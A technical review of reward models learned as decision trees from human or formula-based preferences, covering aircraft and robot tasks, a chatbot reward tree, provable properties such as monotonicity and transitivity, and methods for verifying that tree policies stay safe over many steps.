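The reward function is learned from a person's comparisons between whole trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, but it has to score single timesteps. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) refined the 2021 method into four stages that turn these comparisons into scores for timesteps.

The first stage estimates the total reward $g_i$ (its return) of each trajectory by adjusting the returns until the usual preference formula fits the recorded choices. It then rescales and shifts the returns so that they all have the same sign.

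The second stage spreads each return evenly over the trajectory's timesteps and averages the results within each leaf:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\, g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}},$$

where $T_i$ is the length of trajectory $i$ and $n_{il}$ is the number of timesteps it spends in leaf $l$. Suppose three robot runs of ten steps each have returns of 20, 10 and 0, or 2, 1 and 0 per step. If they spend 1, 3 and 6 steps near an obstacle, the "near" leaf gets $(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 6)/10 = 0.5$. The remaining 9, 7 and 4 steps give the "far" leaf 1.25. The better runs stayed further away, so distance earns more.

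The third stage grows the tree. It tries a test at every midpoint between recorded values of every feature, and adds the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. Bewley and Lecue had instead used the standard rule for regression trees, which reduces the spread of the estimates within each leaf. Growth stops when no single test helps or when the tree reaches 100 leaves. The last stage removes tests one at a time and keeps the version that minimizes the error plus a small penalty for each leaf.

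In each round of the loop, the agent produces a new trajectory, the person compares it with some earlier ones, the program builds a new tree from scratch, and the agent pursues the new reward.

Bewley and Lecue tried their version on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons for each, which take one person roughly an hour. Comparisons from 62 people produced good rewards for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but not for crossing a maze or driving a robot car to a goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor, and some trained agents drove straight on with the goal behind them. Researchers call it causal confusion when a reward favours something that merely accompanied success. A designer could have required that the car's vertical position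 not affect the reward once its distance and bearing to the goal are fixed. This tree breaks that rule, and an exact check would have returned two states that show it.

### Three flying tasks

The 2022 experiments used a simulated jet that manoeuvres relative to a second aircraft. In Follow it joins the other aircraft in formation, in Chase it pursues one that turns at random, and in Land it approaches a runway. The comparisons came from formulas, not from pilots, which let the researchers measure how well each tree recovered the intended reward. For Chase the formula was

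$$R = -\big(|\text{dist} - 20| + 10 \times \text{los error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \times [\text{alt} < 50]\big).$$

Here dist is the distance to the other aircraft, los error is the angle between the jet's nose and the other aircraft, and roll is the bank angle. The last term subtracts 100 whenever the altitude is below 50.

Each run used 1,000 comparisons over 200 trajectories, and the trees could use any of 30 features. The trees settled at around 20 leaves. The researchers scored each reward by its regret ratio, which is 0 if an agent using it does as well as one using the true formula, and 1 if the agent does no better than one acting at random. The table gives the median of ten runs.

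| Task | Neural network | Tree, fewest wrong comparisons | Tree, least spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative ratio means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true formula, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to plan with. The new growth rule helped on every task, but the networks still did better. The gap was widest on Follow, whose formula is a weighted sum that a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less smooth, though three tasks are too few to establish this. Neither kind of model got much worse with a quarter of the data, and both still worked with up to about 20% wrong answers.

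In a later account of the same experiments, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain why they avoided trees trained by gradient descent. The tests in such trees combine many features, which makes them hard to read when there are 30 features. Avoiding these trees also helps verification, because every leaf remains a box.

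### The 17-leaf Chase tree

The best Chase tree has 17 leaves, and its rewards correlate at 0.90 with the true ones on the recorded timesteps. It tests all four features in the formula and several others, such as the speed at which the gap is closing. It splits at an altitude of exactly 50 and gives low rewards below that. But it does not capture the ideal distance of 20, because its lowest distance threshold is 43.3. States at distances 20 and 1 therefore get the same reward if their other features are equal, even though the aircraft nearly touch at distance 1.

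Because each leaf value is an average over recorded timesteps, Bewley and colleagues could trace it back to the data. The region where the tree penalises low flying contains only 30 of about 4,000 timesteps, and these come from just four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory entered this region and the other visited the neighbouring region instead. The trajectory that stayed out was preferred every time.

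Leaf 13 is based on a single timestep from the eighth-best trajectory, so it was given that trajectory's high average reward, although the other aircraft was more than 73 away at the time.

Leaf 16 matters more for the altitude limit. Its true rewards vary widely, and several are very low. Bewley and colleagues remark that a better tree might split it at an altitude of 50. For that split to help, the leaf must contain states on both sides of the limit. The tree gives all of them the same reward, so it doesn't penalize flying too low in that part of the space. A reader who sees the test "altitude below 50" in the diagram could easily conclude that the limit applies everywhere. A program that compares the leaves would return a counterexample in leaf 16.

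### Trees with soft splits

Single-feature tests also suit images badly, since one pixel says little. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, made each test a weighted sum of all the inputs and replaced its yes or no with a probability of going left,

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(w \cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\beta$ sets how sharp the split is. The reward is the average of all the leaf rewards, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. Everything in this formula changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient training can fit the whole tree at once.

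With soft splits, verification is no longer exact. Kalra and Brown do not discuss this, but it follows from their formulas. If the robot's test "distance below 2" becomes soft, tree 1 gives $1 - 4p$ instead of −3 or 1, where $p$ is the weight on the −3 leaf. Every distance then has its own reward, so there are no longer finitely many cells to check. The lowest and highest leaf values are still sound bounds on the reward, and splitting the input space into smaller boxes tightens them. But if the limit to be proved equals the true maximum, this procedure may never finish.

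Kalra and Brown also tested a hard version, which returns the reward of the most probable leaf. This restores a finite list of outputs, but the regions that produce them need not have straight edges. The most probable leaf need not lie on the more probable side of the first split. If the first test sends an input left with probability 0.6 and the next splits evenly, each left leaf has probability 0.3, while a right leaf can have $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. The boundary between a left leaf and a right leaf depends on products of sigmoids and is generally curved.

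If the tree followed only the more probable branch at each test, the test would become $w \cdot x + b \ge 0$, which linear solvers handle exactly. Finding a single tree's highest reward in a region would then take one small linear program per leaf. The leaves' regions would have slanted sides, so methods that rely on boxes would not apply. The resulting reward would also differ from the one used in training, so researchers would have to test whether agents still learn from it.

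Hardening the trees lowered agents' performance in Kalra and Brown's experiments. In small grid worlds made of handwritten digits, agents reached 97% to 98% of the best possible return with soft rewards and 93% to 95% with hard ones. On the video game Breakout, agents typically scored 29 with the best soft tree, 15 to 17 with the hard trees, and 49 with a neural network.

The same paper has an example of a fault that a proof would catch. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre. The training recordings came from random actions, and the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree, with four leaves, rewards an upright pole but has no clear boundary for the cart's position. Agents trained on the hard version of this tree scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting point, but about 8 when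 they started at the edge, where an agent with the true reward scored 172. A neural network reward failed in the same way. Kalra and Brown found the problem by looking at the tree. Someone who didn't know where to look could have found it by using a solver to check whether the reward is always zero beyond 2.4 units.

### A tree on top of a language model

Reward models for chatbots score written answers, which have no short list of measured features. In January 2025 Min Li published Decision-Tree-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which gets its features from a language model with 27 billion parameters. The language model reads a question and an answer and predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A decision tree then compares two answers by the differences between their ratings.

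Li retrained only the last layer of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, to predict human ratings from 0 to 4 in the dataset HelpSteer2. This follows *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, which introduced a reward model with many readable ratings. The tree is at most three tests deep, so it has at most eight leaves. Each leaf holds the share of training pairs in which people preferred the first answer. The first tests are whether the helpfulness ratings differ by more than about 0.03, and large differences lead to leaves with over 85% confidence.

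The model ranked first on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better answer. It scored 95.4% and its base model 94.3%, so it made about a fifth fewer errors. Contamination is less of a concern than usual because the base model's developers had removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the test, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). But Li compared the finished model only with the base, so the gain could come from the extra training on ratings rather than from the tree.

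RewardBench has since become much less useful for comparing models. The base model was still fourth on its leaderboard in September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), but it scored 75.3% on the harder *RewardBench 2* (2025). *RewardBench 2* also raises the suspicion that developers had tuned their models to the first version. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a new network with 4 billion parameters averaged 77.8 across seven tests, against 71.2 for Li's base model, although the new network scored slightly lower on the original RewardBench. On another of the seven, RM-Bench, the best model in the new series scored 96.0 and Li's base model 67.6, in figures that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces. These results are for the base network without Li's tree, but the gap is large enough that the January 2025 model is unlikely to still be among the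 best.

The tree is so small that any question about it can be answered in almost no time. But a proof about the tree doesn't show that the ratings it uses are right, since they come from a network that no one has verified. The ratings are probably more accurate for some qualities than for others. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), the base network scored 50.5 on correctness and between 66 and 70 on the other four qualities.

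### A catalogue of provable properties

Bewley et al. and Kalra and Brown checked their trees by reading them. A single arXiv query in December 2026 found no study that applies MILP or an SMT solver to a reward tree learned from preferences, though one may well exist. The nearest match, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), uses the proof checker Lean to prove general statements about learned rewards and does not deal with trees.

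The results below are therefore derived here by combining the definition of a reward tree with methods that other researchers developed for classifiers. The one exception is the NP-completeness of bounding an ensemble's score, which comes directly from a paper by Kantchelian and colleagues.

In the table, $x$ and $x'$ are inputs that differ only in feature $j$, with $x_j < x'_j$. One tree has $L$ leaves, an ensemble has $T$ leaves in total, and there are $p$ features. The table also shows how the number of steps grows.

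| Property | Formula | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on a region $B$ | $R(x) \le c$ for all $x$ in $B$ | $Lp$ | NP-complete; sound bound in $Tp$ |
| Penalty below a threshold $\tau$ | $R(x) \le R(x') - \delta$ if $x_j < \tau \le x'_j$ | $L^2p$ | NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | $R(x) \le R(x')$ | $L^2p$ | NP-complete; fast if every tree is monotone |
| No effect of feature $j$ | $R(x) = R(x')$ | $L^2p$ | $T^2p$ |
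| Effect of at most $\delta$ | $\lvert R(x) - R(x') \rvert \le \delta$ | $L^2p$ | NP-complete |
| Location of the maximum | $\arg\max_x R(x)$, with a count of the data there | $L$ | NP-hard, then one pass over the data |

#### Bounds and penalties

A program can bound the Chase tree over a region by checking only 17 boxes, each with at most 30 intervals. Bounding an ensemble requires a search, with Veritas or an integer program.

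Choosing $c$ for a reward is difficult because preferences determine which trajectory is better, not where zero lies. For Chase, Bewley and colleagues shifted all returns so that none was negative. The natural rule "the reward is negative below an altitude of 50" therefore fails for every tree they could have learned, however good. Requiring every low state to score worse than every high one does not work either, because the true formula gives −100 to a well-placed jet flying too low and −480 to one at a safe altitude but 500 away from its target.

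The rule in the table avoids both problems by comparing states that differ only in altitude. Under the true formula, dropping below the limit always lowers the reward by exactly 100. A program checks every pair of leaves in which one includes altitudes below 50 and the other includes altitudes of 50 or above. If the two overlap in every other feature, the first must have a value at least $\delta$ lower than the second. A leaf that spans the limit is also paired with itself and fails for every positive $\delta$, which is how the check would find leaf 16.

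#### Monotonicity and independence

For Chase, a designer might require that the reward never rise as the other aircraft drifts out of the line of sight. The tree has 17 leaves, so there are 136 pairs to compare. The ideal distance is 20, so the designer can require that the reward never fall as distance increases up to 20 and never rise beyond it. The Chase tree meets the first condition trivially, because its reward does not change with distance in that range.

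The quickest way to prove that a feature has no effect is to check that none of the tree's tests use it. Such proofs matter for chatbots because reward models tend to favour long answers. Li also published a smaller reward model whose tree tests verbosity in its deeper levels, so this check fails and a program has to compare the leaves. Even when a tree has no such test, this shows only that the verbosity rating has no effect. The network could still rate longer answers higher for helpfulness.

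Ensembles are harder to read, because two trees may both test a feature and cancel each other out. Yet proving that a feature has exactly no effect does not require a search. Take a threshold on feature $j$ and let $g$ be the score just below it minus the score just above it, as a function of the other features. Each leaf with a limit at that threshold adds a constant $c_i$ to $g$ inside a box $B_i$, so

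$$\int g^2 = \sum_{i,k} c_i\, c_k \, \text{vol}(B_i \cap B_k).$$

If $g$ is nonzero anywhere, it is nonzero throughout some cell, so the integral is positive. The feature therefore has no effect exactly when the sum is zero at every threshold. For the robot's speed, with distances from 0 to 10, $g$ is −1 over a length of 2 and 2 over a length of 8, which gives $1 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 8 = 34$, so speed has an effect. The calculation requires a bounded range for each feature. It also requires exact fractions, because rounding could hide a small effect.

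This shortcut no longer works if the designer allows a small effect, because the average can be near zero despite a large change in one tiny cell. Deciding whether such a cell exists is NP-complete. The proof is the same as for monotonicity, with leaf values of 1 and 0.

#### The highest reward and its evidence

A designer should know both where the highest reward is and how much data supports it. In a single tree, that support is the number of timesteps averaged in the best leaf. Because the leaf value $r_l$ is an average over timesteps, it can never exceed the per-step return of the best trajectory. Leaves with a lot of data mix good and bad trajectories, so their values end up near the middle. Extreme values tend to come from leaves with very little data, like leaf 13, so the maximum is likely to come from such a leaf.

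An ensemble can be worse in this respect, because the overlap of leaves from many trees may contain no data, whereas every leaf of a single reward tree needs at least one timestep for its value to be defined. After finding the maximum reward, a program can count the training states in the overlap and compute the highest reward that any training state receives. The difference between the two maxima is how much more reward an agent could gain by reaching states outside the training data.

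In all of these checks, features that depend on each other can produce counterexamples that could never occur. The aircraft study has separate features for distance, horizontal distance and difference in altitude, which are related by Pythagoras' theorem. A box may still contain states with a distance of 10 and a horizontal distance of 50. Linear solvers cannot handle the exact relation, but a designer can add the weaker rule that neither the horizontal distance nor the difference in altitude exceeds the distance.

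### Trees that compare two answers

Li's tree takes the difference $z$ between the ratings of two answers and returns $f(z)$, the probability that the first answer is better. Because it doesn't assign a reward to each answer separately, its preferences can be inconsistent in ways that preferences based on a reward function cannot.

If the two answers change places, $z$ becomes $-z$, and the probabilities should add up to one:

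$$f(z) + f(-z) = 1 \quad \text{for all } z.$$

A tree does not automatically satisfy this rule. Suppose its only test is whether the first answer is more helpful by at least 0.03, with 85% in the "yes" leaf and 20% in the "no" leaf. Two equally helpful answers give 20% in either order, so the model always prefers the second. To check the rule, a program flips the signs of one leaf's limits and tests whether the resulting box overlaps any leaf's box. If it does, the two leaves' values must add up to one. Eight leaves need at most 36 comparisons, and the check generally takes about $L^2p$ operations. The sum-of-squares test above also works for an ensemble, in about $T^2p$ operations, except for differences that fall exactly on a threshold.

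Language models that act as judges often fail this test. Li had 34 of them compare answers in both orders, and even the most consistent gave the same verdict less than 80% of the time. Thirteen did so less than half the time. Li did not allow ties, which explains part of the inconsistency. A tree can be fixed by replacing $f(z)$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(z) + 1 - f(-z)\big)$, which makes the two orders agree.

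Transitivity is the requirement that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. If $u$ is the difference between A and B, and $v$ the difference between B and C, the difference between A and C is $u + v$. The property is therefore

$$f(u) > \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ f(v) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(u + v) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Boxes also make this check simple. Adding every point in one box to every point in another gives a third box, whose limits are the sums of the original limits. For every two leaves that favour the first answer, the program computes this box and looks for an overlap with a leaf that does not. Any overlap gives three sets of ratings that break the rule. The running time is proportional to $L^3p$, and a tree with eight leaves needs at most 45 overlap tests. For an ensemble, an integer program would need three copies of the model, and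 its running time could grow exponentially.

A tree with a narrow band for near-ties, like the one at the top of Li's tree, may fail. For example, such a tree might decide by helpfulness when the helpfulness ratings differ by more than 0.03, and by correctness otherwise.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3 |
| B | 3.02 | 2 |
| C | 3.04 | 1 |

A beats B and B beats C, both on correctness, because the answers in each pair differ in helpfulness by only 0.02. But C beats A, because it is more helpful by 0.04. No assignment of one reward to each answer can reproduce these choices, and which answer is picked as the best of the three depends on which two the program compares first. Making the two orders agree does not remove the cycle.

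A designer can avoid both faults by fitting the tree to ratings of individual answers and comparing the resulting scores. The trees of Bewley and colleagues work this way with trajectories. A model that ranks options by a single score cannot produce a cycle of preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* proves transitivity, among other properties, for learned rewards in Lean.

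## Proving that a tree policy stays safe over many steps (2018–2026)

A reward function scores each state on its own, so proofs about it can ignore how an agent moves from one state to the next. A policy's actions determine which states come next, so a proof that the agent stays safe has to cover the policy and the environment together. Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $S_0$ be the set of allowed starting states. The reachable sets are then

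$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) : s \in S_i \,\},$$

and the policy is safe for $n$ steps if none of the sets $S_0, \dots, S_n$ contains an unsafe state.

Suppose the robot is driving away from a wall. Every quarter of a second its policy, a tree with one test, adds 1 to the speed if the distance is below 2 and adds 2 otherwise. One step is therefore

$$d' = d + \tfrac{v}{4}, \qquad v' = \begin{cases} v + 1 & \text{if } d < 2,\\ v + 2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

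The robot starts at a distance between 1 and 3, with a speed of at least 3 but less than 5. It must never enter the near, fast cell, where the distance is less than 2 and the speed is at least 5.

The policy is safe from every allowed start, but a check on single decisions could still reject it. Such a check might forbid the policy to accelerate past 5 near the wall. The policy breaks this rule at $(1.5, 4.5)$, but by the time the robot's speed is 5.5, its distance is already 2.6. To finish a step at a speed of 5 or more, a robot near the wall must begin it at 4 or more, so it covers at least one unit and ends at a distance of at least 2.

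A policy can be locally robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

### Copying a network into a tree

In 2018 few methods could train a good tree policy directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) first trained a neural network, then used an algorithm called VIPER to train a tree to imitate it. VIPER runs the tree in the game, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would take, and trains a new tree on all the labels so far. The tree therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes.

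An earlier method, DAgger, treats all mistakes alike. VIPER draws its training states with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward the network can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$. The difference is large where one wrong move loses the game. For a perfect score on the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and DAgger one with 7,967.

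Bastani and colleagues first checked the local robustness of the Pong tree, which reads seven measured features instead of pixels. For each of five random states, they computed the largest change that leaves the action the same, in under three seconds. On a separately trained neural network, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. The tree's results are exact, but each covers only one decision. A proof about whole games would have needed equations for how Pong behaves, which the group did not have.

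The verification used a simpler version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so linear constraints describe the game exactly. The property to prove was that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again, so the player never loses. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in ordinary test games, but Z3 found a counterexample by searching a formula with a copy of the policy and the ball's motion for each step. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

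Bastani and colleagues repaired this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the faulty region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved within five seconds that the policy never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a fixed minimum.

Their third task was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, which is about a fifth of a second in the standard simulation. For this proof they replaced the true equations of motion with linear ones, which are close to the true ones while the pole is nearly upright. The proof does not bound the difference, so it is neither an exact proof about the real cart-pole nor a sound bound on it.

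A separate proof concerned stability, which requires the cart and pole to settle at the upright position, not just avoid falling. Neither the network nor its tree copy was stable, although both had perfect scores. A second tree, which copied a classical controller and had linear formulas in its leaves, was proved stable. The proof uses an energy-like function that decreases along every path, and it covers all starting states within 0.03 of the goal in each variable. It also approximates the true motion, this time with polynomials of degree 5.

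None of these results applies to the original networks, because the trees only imitate them. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this problem by converting certain networks into soft decision trees that behave identically.

### What happens between two decisions

A real controller chooses an action at fixed intervals, but the machine keeps moving in between. A drone can leave its safe corridor and return before the next decision, and a proof that covers only the decision times misses this violation. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method that also covers the time between decisions.

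Schilling and colleagues also proved that checking a tree policy over a bounded number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the state. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, whereas checking the robustness of a single tree takes time proportional to its size. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case. The proof builds a simple computer out of a tree policy. Three state variables hold two counters and a line number, the tree's tests look up the current line, and the chosen action changes a counter and moves to another line. An algorithm that could decide whether any such policy reaches its goal could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

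Schilling and colleagues' method follows sets of states forward in time. It describes each set by a polynomial plus an error interval, and computes an enclosure containing every state the system can reach before the next decision. It then passes this set down the tree. If all the states fall on one side of a test, the set stays whole. Otherwise the method replaces the set with a box and splits the box in two. Both the enclosure and the box add states that the system can never reach, and this excess grows from step to step. A tree with $\ell$ leaves can produce up to $\ell^k$ sets after $k$ decisions. In practice, they found that the number of times a set straddles a threshold matters more than the size of the tree.

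| System | Tree nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | follows its corridor to the end (30 decisions) |
| Cart-pole | 5 | pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright, for unlimited time |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 7 and 9 | swings up to the target height |
| Mountain car | 9 | reaches the hilltop within 132 steps |

The drone's tree imitated a network that an earlier group had verified by splitting the starting set into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Verifying the tree took less than seven minutes and did not require splitting the set.

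For cart-pole, the computed sets of pole angles and rotation speeds eventually fell entirely inside sets the method had already covered. No states outside those sets can be reached after that, so the proof holds indefinitely. It doesn't cover the cart's position, which this tree ignores, so the cart might still run off its track. Schilling and colleagues could not verify the harder version of the task, in which the pole starts out hanging down.

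### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction can also prove safety over unlimited time, by checking which groups of states can lead to which others instead of following sets of states through time. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state, and all states with the same answers form one group. The verifier draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can take at least one state of the first group into the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

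For the robot leaving the wall, the predicates "distance below 2" and "speed below 5" give the same four groups as before. One step takes the state $(0.5, 4.5)$, which is near and slow, to about $(1.6, 5.5)$, which is near and fast. This puts an arrow from a starting group to the unsafe one, although no allowed start is closer than 1. The alarm is false, so the verifier adds a predicate, for example "distance below 1", which makes six groups. The group with distances from 1 to 2 and speeds below 5 now leads only to itself and to groups further from the wall, and the robot never comes back from those, so the verifier has proved the policy safe.

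In 2024, Jain and colleagues applied this method, which some of them had earlier developed for neural policies, to tree ensembles. They checked each possible arrow by sending a query about the ensemble to Veritas, which searches combinations of leaves. Veritas accepts only limits on single features, but an arrow depends on equations that link the old state to the new one, such as $v' = v + 1$, so they turned these equations into extra trees. Each extra tree covers a box in which the equation cannot hold, and penalises the action being checked so heavily that the policy can never choose it there. For example, if the equation is $y = x + 1$ and the policy has thresholds at 1.3 for $x$ and 2.4 for $y$, then $y$ must be below 2.3 whenever $x$ is below 1.3, so an extra tree penalises the box with $x$ below 1.3 and $y$ at 2.4 or more. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number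 of variables in an equation, but equations usually have few variables.

For whole-number variables, the extra trees list every forbidden combination and the queries are exact. Jain and colleagues state a similar theorem for several equations over real-valued variables, but their construction tests each equation separately. In the robot's example, the policy never tests speed. To enter the near, fast group from a distance of at least 1, the robot would need a speed below 4 to satisfy the distance equation and a speed of at least 4 to satisfy the speed equation, which is impossible. But each condition can hold somewhere in the box, so the construction adds no penalty and draws an arrow for a transition that can't happen. Such an arrow can cause a false alarm, but it can't lead the method to certify an unsafe policy as safe.

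The test problems included stacking blocks, delivering packages, storing aircraft parts for Airbus without filling every rack, and steering a small robot by laser distance sensors. Gurobi matched Veritas's speed only on the smallest block problems, and Z3 never did. On all other problems, Veritas was at least ten times faster. Almost every tree policy was also faster to verify than the network it imitated, often by several orders of magnitude, and the trees performed nearly as well on most tasks. Some proofs that took seconds for the trees did not finish within the 12-hour limit for the networks.

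nuXmv, a general tool for verifying hardware and software, was a closer rival. Its own version of predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every problem, but its other methods were faster on some tasks, and Jain and colleagues put their own approach ahead on about half of the benchmarks.

Jain and colleagues copied a steering network that drives into walls, but the resulting tree policies were safe because they rotate at the last moment. Nothing in the training rewarded this rotation, and the group calls it a coincidence.

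### Exact search when every variable is a whole number

If all variables are whole numbers with fixed limits, a verifier can compute the reachable set itself. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, a 2026 workshop paper by Schubert and Höller, does this with decision diagrams, the compact graphs that XCount uses for counting. A single diagram can represent a very large set of states, and the verifier computes all their successors at once. It stops when it finds an unsafe state or when a round adds no new states, and the answer is exact in either case.

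The hard part is working out which states lead to which action. Doing this in advance for the whole state space usually took far longer than the search. In each round, the fastest version does it only for the states it has just reached. The table compares this version with predicate abstraction on policies from the 2024 benchmarks.

| Task | Trees | Depth | Predicate abstraction | Search with diagrams |
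|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 4, boosted | 20 | 4 | 4 s | 2 s |
| Blocksworld 6, boosted | 20 | 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| Blocksworld 6, forest | 10 | 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| Blocksworld 8, boosted | 30 | 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| Blocksworld 8, forest | 30 | 15 | unfinished | unfinished |

A version that computes all the actions in advance settled the last policy in a little over an hour. Of the 30 policies, only one remains unsettled, a boosted ensemble with 20 trees of depth 8. The search showed that this ensemble cannot reach an unsafe state within 28 steps.

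### Propagating boxes through a policy

Most physical systems have real-valued states, and their reachable sets usually can't be computed exactly. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) return to following sets of states step by step, and use the failures they find to retrain the policy. Their policies are single trees of depth 7, trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than by copying a neural network.

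One step of their verifier has four parts, which the robot leaving the wall can illustrate:

1. **Split.** The tree's threshold cuts the starting box at a distance of 2. The near piece has distances from 1 to 2, the far piece from 2 to 3, and both have speeds from 3 to 5. This part is exact, because cutting a box along a threshold gives two boxes.
2. **Move.** The verifier applies the equations to the limits of each piece. The near piece becomes a box with distances from 1.75 to 3.25 and speeds from 4 to 6, and the far piece one with distances from 2.75 to 4.25 and speeds from 5 to 7.
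3. **Reduce.** It deletes any box that lies inside another box with the same last action. Here neither does.
4. **Check.** It tests whether a box overlaps the unsafe region.

The near piece fails the check because its new box contains $(1.75, 5.5)$. But a robot could reach that state only from a speed of 4.5 and a distance of 0.625, which is not an allowed start. The error comes from the second part. Faster robots get further, so the states reachable from the near piece form a slanted parallelogram, and the box around it adds corners that no robot reaches.

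Together the boxes contain every state that the agent can reach, so a "safe" verdict is a proof. König and colleagues also round every limit outwards so that rounding errors cannot invalidate it. An "unsafe" verdict is weaker, because it may rest on a corner of a box that the agent can't reach. Using smaller boxes can rule out such corners. If the verifier cuts the near piece at a speed of 4, the slower half ends at speeds below 5 and the faster half at distances of at least 2, so both pass the safety check.

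The verifier can also use zonotopes, shapes whose sides come in parallel pairs and may be slanted. Linear motion turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so it adds no error. But a threshold cuts a zonotope into pieces that usually aren't zonotopes, and the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the policies switch actions often, and zonotopes for mountain car, where position and speed are closely linked.

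After a single cart-pole step, the boxes were only slightly too large, with a median excess of at most 0.02% of a box's width. The excess builds up, though, because a box that slightly overlaps the next leaf's region produces an extra piece with a different action. When the starting states behind a reported failure were divided into 16 parts, all the parts stayed safe beyond the reported step in 16 of 21 cases. The verifier therefore often reports the first cart-pole failure too early. Its reports were far more reliable on mountain car, where 98.6% of the regions without a safety proof contained a real failure.

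### Failures as starting points for training

Ordinary training may never visit the rare states from which a policy fails, so VESPA takes each box that leaves the safe region, traces it back through the recorded actions, and starts half of the new training episodes in the resulting region. It goes back, by 10 steps for cart-pole, because an agent that starts at the failure cannot recover and so learns nothing. VESPA then verifies the retrained tree and keeps it only if it can be proved safe for at least as many steps as the old one.

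On cart-pole, an agent fails if the pole tilts by more than about 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. König and colleagues aimed to prove that the agent would stay safe for 200 steps. With VESPA, the mean number of steps proved safe over 48 runs rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop with ordinary training starts reached at least 85.2 steps, and needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two.

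No run reached 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory, so the final figure is a lower bound and some of the policies may be safe for much longer. The starting figure also describes a selected group, because König and colleagues left out 13 training runs whose trees exhausted the memory before the verifier found any failure. As the proofs grew longer, the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps because the retraining episodes ended at step 200 and the evaluation went on to step 500.

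König and colleagues report that their proofs for tree policies on cart-pole cover about nine times as many steps as earlier ones, using the ten steps proved in 2018 as the baseline. The 2023 proof by Schilling and colleagues has no time limit, but it applies to a much smaller tree and covers only the pole's angle.

In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the property to verify is that it reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. The verifier divided the starting positions into 16,384 strips. At first it could prove success for an average of 55.7% of the strips, and it could not prove success for all of them for any of the 12 policies. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every starting position. Without the counterexamples, 46 did, so most of the improvement came from repeated retraining and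 verification, with a smaller gain from the choice of starting points. The average return on this task rose from 84 to 92.

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repair a policy by editing its leaves. Retraining would change the whole policy without guaranteeing that any particular failure disappears. They first look for faults, decisions that lead from a state where safety is still certain to one where it no longer is. An integer program then finds the smallest change to the leaf values that makes the policy choose differently in all the states where faults occur. This is much easier than repairing a neural network, because only one leaf per tree affects the decision in each state, whereas any weight in a network might.

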